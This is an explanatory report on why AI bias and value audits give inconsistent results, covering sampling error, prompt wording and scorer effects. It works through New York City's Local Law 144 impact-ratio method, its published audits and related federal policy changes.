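# Writing AI audit requirements when bias and value measurements are unreliable

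## Why two measurements of the same AI system can disagree

An AI audit examines an AI system against a stated standard, such as whether a program that ranks job applicants treats men and women alike. Some companies commission audits voluntarily, while others are required to have them. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, the European Union's AI Act requires recruitment systems to be assessed for bias, and other rules require evidence that a language model (a system such as ChatGPT, which generates text) is politically neutral or conforms to values that a government has set. An audit mandate is a law, contract term or settlement that requires someone to measure an AI system and to report the result or act on it.

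An audit result depends on the test as well as the system, and such mandates do not account for this. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reviews earlier audits of Jev, a model that selects among listed options. A vendor swapped the pronouns in its test cases and reported that verdicts shifted with gender by 1 to 18 percent across Jev and a second model. Another audit of Jev found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, partly because the model could choose a "don't know" option. When a third study removed that option, the abstentions became confident stereotyped choices. A company using Jev could therefore truthfully cite whichever audit it preferred.

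### The duty, the measurement and the finding

Rules on AI often fail to distinguish the duty to measure, the measurement, and the legal finding. The duty to measure is a legal obligation that specifies who must test, how often, and what happens if they do not. The measurement is what an auditor does with a particular instrument, meaning a test procedure with its own questions or data and its own scoring. The legal finding is the conclusion someone draws from the result, such as "this tool discriminates". For example, an auditor may report that a hiring tool advanced 40 percent of the men who applied and 34 percent of the women. Whether that gap is unlawful depends on legal tests that the auditor did not run.

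Lawmakers have specified duties in far more detail than how to measure compliance with them. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act, the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and a Chinese national standard all call for documented evaluation evidence, but none prescribes a specific academic benchmark (a published set of test questions with a scoring method). Somebody else then has to choose how to measure the system, and that choice can determine the result.

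### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A bathroom scale is unreliable if it shows 70 kilograms, then 74, then 68 for a person who has only stepped off and on again. Audits have to meet a stricter standard than giving the same result when the same test is rerun. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, call an instrument reliable if its verdict on a model would hold on a fresh sample of questions.

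Validity is how well a measurement captures the property the rule is about, which measurement theory calls the construct. A written driving exam can give a learner the same mark every week and still be a poor measure of whether the learner can merge onto a motorway. In hiring, the most basic validity check is whether a tool picks the better candidate. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 96 percent of résumé pairs where one candidate was clearly better qualified. Models did worse as the two résumés grew more alike. A bias audit would not detect this weakness, because even a tool that picked at random would treat every group equally.

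An experiment at Google shows how much a score can depend on the definition of success. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks were grouped into families of four close variants, and each model answered each task six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues then used the same answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants in a family right on four tries each, with no failures in the sixteen tries. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent.

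The models also differ more on the stricter measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on complete families. A regulator who asks for "accuracy" without specifying the measure could receive either one.

### Where the variation comes from

Every audit uses a sample of people, records or questions, and a different sample would give a somewhat different result. The samples are often small. Guey and colleagues ran ten bias tests, each with 12 to 40 questions. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of how much data auditors need, found that with 70 percent less data, only 68 percent of the estimates stayed within the range given by the full data. The sample can also differ between the groups being compared. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models job applications, loan files and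 emergency-room cases that differed only in the applicant's name. In one part of the hiring test, however, the two groups had different applications, and Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale when the instructions changed. On applications that both groups shared, the effect shrank to 0.01.

Two measurements can also disagree because they word the same question differently, and a language model responds to the exact text. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) gave eight models 200 stereotyped statements and asked whether they agreed with each, using five equivalent phrasings. The answer changed across phrasings in 17.1 percent of cases. Some of that was noise, so they also compared three different wordings with three repeats of the same wording. Answers changed in 10.5 percent of cases with different wordings and 6.3 percent with the same wording. Wording can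 also change how models rank. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a bias test for Bangladesh, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models under one Bangla wording and the most biased under another, although a change in the computing service used for some runs may have contributed.

The format of the answer can matter more than the wording of the question. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues asked models about one person at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") and then made them choose between two. In one set of scenarios, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B showed no measurable gender preference when asked about one person, but when forced to choose, it favored women by 0.77 on a scale where 1 is total preference. The direction of a rating scale can also change the result. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, reports that reversing the scale raised one model's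 refusal rate on questions about intelligence from 10 to 61 percent.

Vohra and Ravikiran, by contrast, found that rewording the instructions had no detectable effect on their hiring test. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups, across rating, yes-or-no and ranking formats, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Their ranking format allowed ties and included candidates of varying quality, while Marcuzzi and colleagues forced the model to choose without any relevant information. When the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer, Marcuzzi and colleagues also found no significant difference between formats. The two papers are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that format matters most when the model has little other information. Vohra and Ravikiran did find one effect of the test itself. Being listed first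 improved a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, though the data cannot establish that the order effect is larger.

Asking a model the same question again can also produce a different answer. A language model draws each word from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most probable word and so repeat itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that an open model produced 80 different texts when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers varied because of the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits,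 and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. A tiny difference can change one word, and the text diverges from there. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Many of these differences don't affect an audit, since two differently worded answers can carry the same verdict. But at temperature zero, a model that would answer "yes" in 60 percent of ordinary conversations may answer "yes" every time, and the audit then describes behavior that users never encounter. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, makes the general point that reproducible outputs do not guarantee validity.

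The system may also change between the audit and its use. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a "silent update" as a change in a deployed system that materially affects its behavior without public disclosure. A new safety filter or a revised set of hidden instructions is enough, even if the model itself stays the same. They examined nine companies that sell access to their models, and none published information that would let an outsider confirm that the model on offer is the one in the safety documents. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this problem, because it does not keep the version constant. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 points of access to models every hour for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes at 29 of them. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new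 hardware, so the count measures instability in the service as a whole.

Someone must then turn the answers into scores, and human scorers disagree, especially on subjective matters. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had people rate sentences and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.86 for how positive a sentence was and 0.68 for how toxic. Auditors increasingly use another language model as the scorer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found these AI scorers good on average, with 96.5 percent accuracy in marking answers right or wrong, but changing only the rating scale moved a scorer's average by up to 0.93 points out of seven. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) note in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing the scorer can change a score even when the answers stay the same. Software errors can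 also distort scores. A script that Li and colleagues used in their own audit could read only 44 percent of one model's answers to a truthfulness test, and it marked the rest wrong.

Finally, two measurements can disagree because they measure different constructs. "Gender bias in hiring" can mean that a tool changes its verdict when a woman's name replaces a man's on the same résumé. It can also mean that the tool advances a smaller share of women than of men, which the impact ratio in New York City's law measures. Suppose a tool rewards uninterrupted employment, and female applicants are less likely than male applicants to have it. Swapping the names will show no bias, but the selection rates will show a gap, and both measurements will be correct. Different definitions of bias are also the most likely reason that the tests Guey and colleagues compared rank models differently.

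### Random and systematic error

Sampling error is the difference between a result and the true value caused by testing only a sample. Auditors express its likely size with a confidence interval, a range around the result computed by a method that would cover the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95 percent. If half of the people in a random sample of 100 pass a screening tool, the interval runs from about 40 to 60 percent. With 400 people it is about half as wide, and narrowing it to 49 to 51 percent takes roughly 10,000. Detecting a small disparity therefore takes much more data than detecting a large one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases in language models with an average size of 3.4 percentage points. The intervals were 5.7 points wide on average, even with 766 to 2,500 pairs of cases behind each, and 17 of the 52 included zero. In one of these, a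 hiring test of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the estimated effect of being male was a loss of 3 points, with an interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.3.

Errors of this kind are random. They fall on either side of the truth, and their effect on the average shrinks with more data. A systematic error pushes every result the same way, so more data does not remove it. If a scale reads two kilograms too high, the average of a thousand weighings will be precise but still two kilograms too high. The confidence interval usually doesn't reflect this error because it covers sampling error alone.

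Both kinds appear in *Humanity's First Exam*. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from perfect consistency came from tasks a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from tasks it got right on some tries and wrong on others. More tries would have averaged out only the second half.

Gan and colleagues measured the difference by simulating audits with a budget of 200 answers per model and comparing each result with the model's average over 360 wordings. Audits that used a single wording for all 200 answers missed that average by 10.63 points, while those that spread the answers across wordings and statements missed it by 1.86. The average is a product of the benchmark, not an independent truth about bias, but the comparison still holds because the peculiarities of a single wording affect every answer, and varying the wording at random lets such peculiarities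 partly cancel. The same reasoning applies to scorers, although few audits use more than one.

### False pass and false fail

When a rule sets a limit on a measurement, error of either kind can put a system on the wrong side of that limit. A false pass occurs when a system that breaks the rule passes the test, and a false fail occurs when a system that follows the rule fails it. In an invented example, a rule allows biased answers to at most 5 percent of questions, and the test uses 100 questions drawn at random. A model with a true rate of 7 percent will pass about 29 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 4 percent will fail about 21 percent of the time. With 1,000 questions, the false passes drop below 1 percent and the false fails to about 5 percent. If the scorer overlooked half of the biased answers, adding questions would not help, because the model with a true rate of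 7 percent would appear to have a rate of 3.5 percent.

A false pass and a false fail harm different people. A false pass harms the people the system judges, such as job applicants or borrowers, and competitors who spent money on complying. A false fail costs the vendor sales or a needless redesign, and deprives customers of a tool that was within the rules. A false fail is also more likely to be corrected, because the vendor sees the result and has good reason to contest it, whereas an applicant turned down by a wrongly approved tool will seldom learn that there was anything to contest.

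For a given test, a stricter limit produces fewer false passes but more false fails, and anyone writing a decision rule that accounts for measurement error has to state which of the two it is meant to prevent. The choice of scorer can also reduce one kind of error and increase the other, without anyone deciding that it should. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured the share of each AI scorer's mistakes that came from accepting a wrong answer. Switching scoring models changed that share by as much as 56.1 percentage points, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

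## The calculation New York City's hiring-tool law prescribes

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Unlike most lawmakers, the city prescribes the audit method, in a rule that took effect on July 5, 2023. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* gives formulas, data requirements and two worked examples. The rule leaves auditors little room to choose a convenient test, but it sets no limit a tool must meet and does not require auditors to report how uncertain their numbers are.

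### Who must audit and what they must publish

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation about a job applicant or an employee up for promotion. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the rule, this happens when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including ones people reached. A résumé screener therefore counts even if a manager makes the final choice. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight appears to fall outside the law.

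The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in them. A vendor may still arrange the audit, as one does in the rule's first example. Before using the tool, the employer must publish the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the results. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice.

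The rule does not penalize a bad result. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one that publishes a ratio of 1, although it may face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

### From counts to a ratio

The auditor first calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40 percent. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group:

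impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The most selected group has a ratio of 1. A ratio of 0.8 means a group's applicants advanced at four-fifths of the top group's rate. The auditor makes this comparison between men and women, then among seven categories of race and ethnicity, then among the fourteen combinations of the two. The auditor excludes applicants whose sex or race is unknown from the calculation but must report how many there were.

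Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above that median. The scoring rate replaces the selection rate in the formula.

Comparing how many people in each group score above the median can hide large differences between groups. The department's page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, includes a comment from Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems, warning that this measure can be misleading when scores fall into two clusters. Suppose half of the men score 95 and half score 45, while half of the women score 55 and half score 5. With equal numbers of men and women, the median is 50. Half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1, even though an employer that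 interviews everyone who scores above 60 would interview only men.

Tied scores cause another problem. If a tool rates applicants from one to five and gives more than half of them a five, the median is five and nobody scores above it. Every scoring rate is then zero, and the ratio is undefined.

### Which data the auditor may use

The audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. These records may come from several employers, and an employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

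Pooling produces larger samples, but it can also create or hide a disparity. For example, two employers might use the same tool, with one advancing half of its male and female applicants and the other advancing a tenth of each. If 900 men and 100 women apply to the first employer, and 100 men and 900 women to the second, the pooled selection rates are 46 percent for men and 14 percent for women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.30, although neither employer favored men or women. Pooling can also hide a serious disparity at one employer by combining its data with data from employers that have none. The rule does not require separate results for each employer or job.

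If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", the employer may use test data instead, which can include invented applicants. The rule does not define the phrase. Statisticians call a difference significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large, so the term describes a result, not an audit. Read literally, the clause would mean that there is hardly ever enough data on a tool that treats everyone equally, because there is no difference to find. The department probably meant enough data to detect a disparity of a certain size, but then it needed to state that size and how likely the audit should be to detect it.

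The rule's examples do not fill this gap. Six months of an employment agency's records are insufficient in one example, and three years of an employer's records are sufficient in another, but neither example gives a number of applicants. Holistic AI and retrain.ai, which makes hiring software, both raised the question of sample size in January 2023, before the city adopted the rule. The omission lets an employer argue for test data when its real records might look worse. The employer must explain why it did not use historical data and how it obtained the test data, but there is no standard for checking the explanation.

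### The city's example with margins of error

The rule's first example is a résumé screener used on 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. Of the fourteen groups defined by sex and race, white men have the highest selection rate, at 52.2 percent (215 of 412). Among Native American and Alaska Native women, 7 of 17 advance, or 41.2 percent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.789. Among Black men, 95 of 226 advance, for a ratio of 0.806.

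The evidence that the tool disproportionately excludes a group is much stronger for Black men than for Native American women. But a reader would probably judge these numbers by the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of such exclusion, known as adverse impact. By that rule, the tool has a problem with Native American women and none with Black men.

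A confidence interval shows why. Let R be the impact ratio, with *a* of *n* people selected in the group and *b* of *m* in the comparison group. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, because on that scale a halving and a doubling are equally far from no difference. The 95 percent interval for the logarithm is

ln(R) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)

For Native American women, ln(R) is −0.237 and the square root is 0.294. The interval for the logarithm runs from −0.813 to 0.339, which converts to ratios of 0.44 to 1.40. These women could be advancing at less than half the rate of white men or at a rate 40% higher. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The same calculation gives the following results for other groups.

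| Group, compared with white men | Selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 0.789 | 0.44 to 1.40 |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 0.806 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| Asian women | 135 of 295 | 0.877 | 0.75 to 1.02 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 15 of 32 | 0.898 | 0.61 to 1.31 |

The ratio for Native American women fails the four-fifths rule, but its interval includes 1, which means no disparity, so the data are compatible with equal treatment. The ratio for Black men passes the rule even though its interval excludes 1, so their data are not compatible with equal treatment, at least when they are compared with white men alone.

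Employers publish the audit result before they go on using the tool with new applicants. For anyone who wants to know how the tool is likely to treat those people, last year's applicants are a sample, so these counts need an interval. They would not need one if the audit only described the past year, because the auditor has the records of everyone who applied.

The rule makes one allowance for small groups. The auditor may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, provided that the published summary justifies the omission and still gives the group's size and rate. The 41 Native American applicants in the example are 1.6 percent of the total, so the auditor could lawfully omit their ratio, the only one below 0.8.

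However, a percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to measure. In the rule's second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Four of them are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, who make up 2.4 percent of the data, so the auditor must calculate a ratio for them. At an employer with 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900. A minimum number of people would be a better threshold.

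The first example also contains an arithmetic error. Its race table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom 204 advanced. In the combined-group table, Hispanic men and women total 395 applicants, of whom 172 advanced. The totals for men and women match the second set. The first set has 13 more applicants but 32 more people selected, which is impossible if the two tables describe the same audit. With the smaller figures, the Hispanic impact ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.84. Auditors could catch such errors by checking that their tables agree, but the rule does not require this check.

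### Dividing by the highest rate

Even a perfectly fair tool will select some groups at higher rates than others by chance. The impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest rate, which is often high partly by chance, so the ratio tends to exaggerate disparities. The exaggeration grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the groups get larger.

Suppose a tool advances applicants by tossing a coin, and there are fourteen groups of 30 people. On average, 15 people in each group will advance. But the group with the most will typically have about 20 and the group with the fewest about 10, so the lowest impact ratio will be near 0.53. At least one group will fall below 0.8 in more than 99.9 percent of such audits. The lowest ratio would typically be a little above 0.8 with two groups of 30, and about 0.82 with fourteen groups of 300.

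The culture-fit example has this problem. Ten of its fourteen combined groups have ratios below 0.8, but the 95 percent interval includes 1 for seven of those ten. Three of the four Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest scoring rate, 75 percent. If the fourth had also scored above it, in place of a white woman, the highest rate would have been 100 percent, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1 to 0.75 without any change in their own scores.

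This also weakens the finding about Black men in the first example. The interval from 0.67 to 0.96 would be right if the auditor had decided to compare Black men with white men before seeing the data. Instead, the rule selects white men because they had the highest selection rate, and it compares the other thirteen groups with them. A chi-square test of whether all fourteen groups could share one true selection rate gives a p-value of about 0.26, which means that a tool that treated the groups identically would produce differences at least this large in about a quarter of audits. The same test on the seven racial categories, with the Hispanic figures corrected, gives about 0.05, which is borderline. The example therefore gives some evidence of a racial disparity, but weaker evidence than a single comparison suggests.

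Chance is less of a problem for large employers. The hospital system NYU Langone told the city that it received 368,536 applications in its 2022 fiscal year. A group that submitted 1 percent of them would account for almost 3,700 applications. But the applications were for many different jobs, so the difficulties with pooled data remain.

### Other measures, and the case for the simple ratio

One alternative is to compare each group with all other applicants combined, whose rate is much steadier than that of the group that happened to have the highest rate. In the first example, this raises the ratio from 0.79 to 0.87 for Native American women and from 0.81 to 0.87 for Black men. The interval for Black men is 0.75 to 1.03, so the evidence against equal treatment is no longer conclusive. However, if a tool favors one large group, this method dilutes that group's advantage by averaging its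 rate with those of other groups.

An auditor could also report the difference between rates in percentage points. Selection rates of 4 and 5 percent give the same ratio as rates of 40 and 50 percent, but the gap is one applicant in every hundred in the first case and ten in the second. Rates of 96 and 98 percent give a reassuring ratio of 0.98, even though one group is rejected twice as often as the other.

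For tools that give scores, a better measure would use all the scores, not only the median. The auditor could calculate how often a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman. In the invented case above, where the official ratio was 1, the answer is 75 percent. If the employer uses a cutoff, the selection rate at that cutoff would be even more relevant.

The simple ratio still has much in its favor, because anyone can recalculate it from four counts and an auditor cannot adjust it by choosing a different model or set of test questions. When several measures are available, a vendor can ask for the one that looks best. The final rule also requires employers to publish the number of applicants in each category, which an earlier draft did not make clear. Readers can use those numbers and the selection rates to calculate the confidence intervals. Adding the intervals to the required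 tables would therefore take auditors almost no extra work, and the law could keep the simple ratio.

No version of the ratio shows whether the tool is better than what it replaced. One commenter, who gave only the name Tim, told the city that recruiters often reject people after a ten-second look at a résumé and keep no record of their reasons. The law doesn't require an equivalent audit of recruiters, so a published ratio of 0.85 may be better or worse than the recruiters' ratio was.

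### The federal rules behind the calculation

The department described its calculation as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule, but they also allow agencies to act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and to discount a larger one if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. New York adopted the ratio without the four-fifths threshold or these qualifications.

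Under federal law, the ratio is only a first step in deciding whether an employer discriminated. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, and the Supreme Court decided in 1971 that this includes "disparate impact", meaning a neutral-seeming practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group. Congress accepted that interpretation in 1991. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff can respond that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Guidelines describe how an employer can support its defense with a validation study, for example by showing that test scores predict performance at work. New York's audit does not go on to examine whether a tool is job-related or whether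 a less harmful alternative exists.

The federal government now wants to abandon the Guidelines. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion dated June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so if employers can be liable for the effect alone, they will make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits, which is itself discrimination. Its main example is New Haven, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The office would treat disparate impact only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination, and would require employers to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It also objects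 to the burden of validation studies, for which the Guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

The statistics of small groups partly support this argument. An employer that tried to keep all fourteen ratios above 0.8 would often be responding to chance variation, and might start adjusting its decisions by race because of it. But requiring disparities to be statistically significant would remove most of those false alarms without requiring evidence of intent. The constitutional objection is broader, since it would also apply to large, well-measured disparities.

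The opinion does not change the law by itself. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) adds that withdrawing the Guidelines could hurt employers, because courts have long accepted validation under them as a defense. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to complete the withdrawal in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports the latest step on record, which is that the proposal went to the White House for review.

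New York's ratio would still apply, because the city's rule contains the whole formula. A separate EEOC plan could do more damage to the audits, because it would end the Guidelines' requirement that employers keep records that can be used to analyze their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Auditors need these records, which are often incomplete already.

The racial categories are more vulnerable to federal changes than the ratio is. The city's rule and the law's definition of a bias audit both take these categories from the EEO-1, a form that companies with at least 100 employees have had to file with the federal government every year. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the form. It argued that collecting racial data from every large employer, without any allegation of discrimination, may violate the Constitution and may encourage employers to discriminate against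 people who are not considered minorities. The agency also cited the time and money the form requires, which it had estimated at 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year.

On December 8, 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that investigators can still subpoena the data when they need it. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the agency, told NPR that the reports helped investigators decide which employers to examine. A subpoena cannot easily do this, because the agency must choose an employer before it can demand records. But the EEO-1 counts employees, not applicants, so it could never show directly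 whether a hiring tool was biased.

The vote creates a drafting problem for New York. The city defines its categories as those that employers are "required" to report, so once the federal requirement ends, an employer could argue that there are none. The city could reasonably answer that it meant the categories in use when it passed the law, but the categories have changed before. The form had no category for people of two or more races until a revision the EEOC announced in 2005. The city could settle the matter by listing the categories in its own law.

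## What New York's published audits show and how the city enforced the law

Employers began publishing the results of New York's calculation in July 2023. Many of the audits lack the data to show whether a tool treats groups alike, and most employers have published no audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports posted by 31 employers and vendors. Some reports cover several tools or jobs, so there are 116 audits in total. Three auditing firms produced more than half of the reports.

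The search took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no public register and employers post audits in different parts of their websites. Some employers posted the second year's report at the same web address as the first, which erased the earlier one. One report disappeared before the researchers saved a copy, so they had to exclude it. They probably missed other audits.

### Ratios below 0.8 and above 1

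In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for the combinations), and small groups often fall below 0.8 by chance, so this figure does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Real racial disparities would produce this pattern, but so would chance, because a comparison by sex involves only two groups and both are usually large. Gerchick and colleagues did not test which gaps were too large to be explained by chance.

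An earlier collection gives a more favorable impression. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) gathered 386 ratios from 13 different reports in the law's first months, and only nine, or 2.3 percent, were below 0.8. Much of the contrast arises because this percentage is a share of ratios, while the other figure is the share of audits with at least one low ratio. If each of the 23 ratios in an audit had a 2.3 percent chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42 percent of audits would contain at least one. A vendor who says that almost all ratios are above 0.8 and a critic who says that half of all audits contain a low one could therefore both be right.

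Under the city's definition, no ratio can be above 1, because the auditor divides by the highest rate. Yet 54 percent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which audited HireVue's hiring software for four employers. DCI's way of combining data sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate. The only other audit with such ratios appears to have ignored groups smaller than 2 percent of the data when choosing the highest rate, which is a sensible precaution against chance results but is not the city's formula. The 54 percent therefore mostly reflects one firm's method and is weak evidence of general confusion among auditors.

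In some tables, the selection rate did not even equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. For two tools from HackerRank, which sells programming tests, being selected was bad for the applicant; one of them detects plagiarism. If a group's ratio for such a tool is 0.5, the tool flags its members half as often as members of the most flagged group, so a low ratio favors them. The city's formula does not distinguish these tools from those where being selected is good for the applicant.

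### Test data and pooled data

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants. Another 16 percent used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the source for the remaining 9 percent.

Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so the ratios would differ from 1 only by chance, however biased the real tool was. Another audit used data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The city has no standard for rejecting data like this.

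Historical data can also be uninformative about a particular employer, because auditors may pool records from several. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in different companies' reports, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted some results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. Pooling would explain the identical results, but readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Employers using the same software also set their own cutoffs, so a pooled result may not describe any single employer's hiring process.

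The yearly requirement has not ensured fresh data either. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. A few of the follow-ups appeared to cover the same period as the 2023 reports. An auditor who repeats the calculation on old records cannot detect a change in the tool, and most reports did not identify the version tested.

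Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors who had struggled to get the data they thought they needed, according to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues. The auditors also worried that the law leaves so much to interpretation that a company acting in bad faith could choose favorable data or comply in form only.

Some audit reports grade the tool, although the law sets no pass mark. One auditor states whether a tool "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants is unknown, and researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one. Another report, based only on test data, color-coded its results green, yellow or red, and every result for the tool was green. Published results probably look better than audit results as a whole, because an employer that receives a bad audit can stop using the tool and publish nothing.

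### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Missing demographic data is the most serious measurement problem in these audits. Applicants can usually decline to state their race or sex, and 83 percent of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, applicants of unknown race or sex far outnumbered the rest. New York's auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios, while some regulators elsewhere have companies estimate race from names and addresses.

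Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each ratio. Suppose that *s* of the *n* known members of a group advanced, that the highest selection rate of any group is *h*, and that the group of *x* further applicants is unknown. The group's ratio is lowest if all *x* people belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if they all belong to the group and all advanced. If the highest rate stays the same, the ratio must lie between these limits:

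s / (n + x) ÷ h ≤ impact ratio ≤ (s + x) / (n + x) ÷ h

The city's example of a résumé screener shows how wide the limits can be. The tool advanced 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent), a ratio of 0.84. According to a note under the tables, it also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and none advanced, the rate for Black applicants would be 26.6 percent (170 of 640) and the ratio 0.51. If all 250 were Black and all advanced, the rate would be 65.6 percent (420 of 640) and the ratio 1.27. Black applicants would then be the most selected group, so under the rule their ratio would be 1 and the ratio for white applicants would be 0.79.

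Sampling error alone gives a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 0.96 for the same ratio, less than a third as wide as the range from missing data. With ten times as many applicants, the sampling interval would shrink to about a third of its current width, but the limits for missing data would not change if the same share of people remained unknown.

A small number of unknown people can put a ratio in doubt. The lower limit equals the reported ratio multiplied by *n*/(*n* + *x*), where *n* is the number of known members of the group and *x* is the number of unknown people. In the same example, 22 unknown applicants could bring the ratio for Black applicants below 0.8, and three could do so for the 41 Native American applicants. Even a group with a reported ratio of 1 could be below 0.8 if there were more than a quarter as many unknown people as known members.

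Across the published audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in this worst case. The calculation's main strength is that it requires no guess about who the missing people are. But it treats each ratio separately, and the ratios could not all be that low together, because the same 250 people cannot all be Black and also all be Asian. A tool that advanced nearly half of the known applicants is also very unlikely to have rejected everyone else. The 70 percent is therefore the share of ratios for which the audits cannot rule out a value below 0.8, and it does not estimate how many tools have a disparity.

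More extreme values than these are possible, because the calculation holds the other groups' rates fixed. Suppose 170 of the 250 unknown people were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the other 80 were Native American applicants who advanced. Native American applicants would then have the highest selection rate, and the ratio for Black applicants would fall to 0.37.

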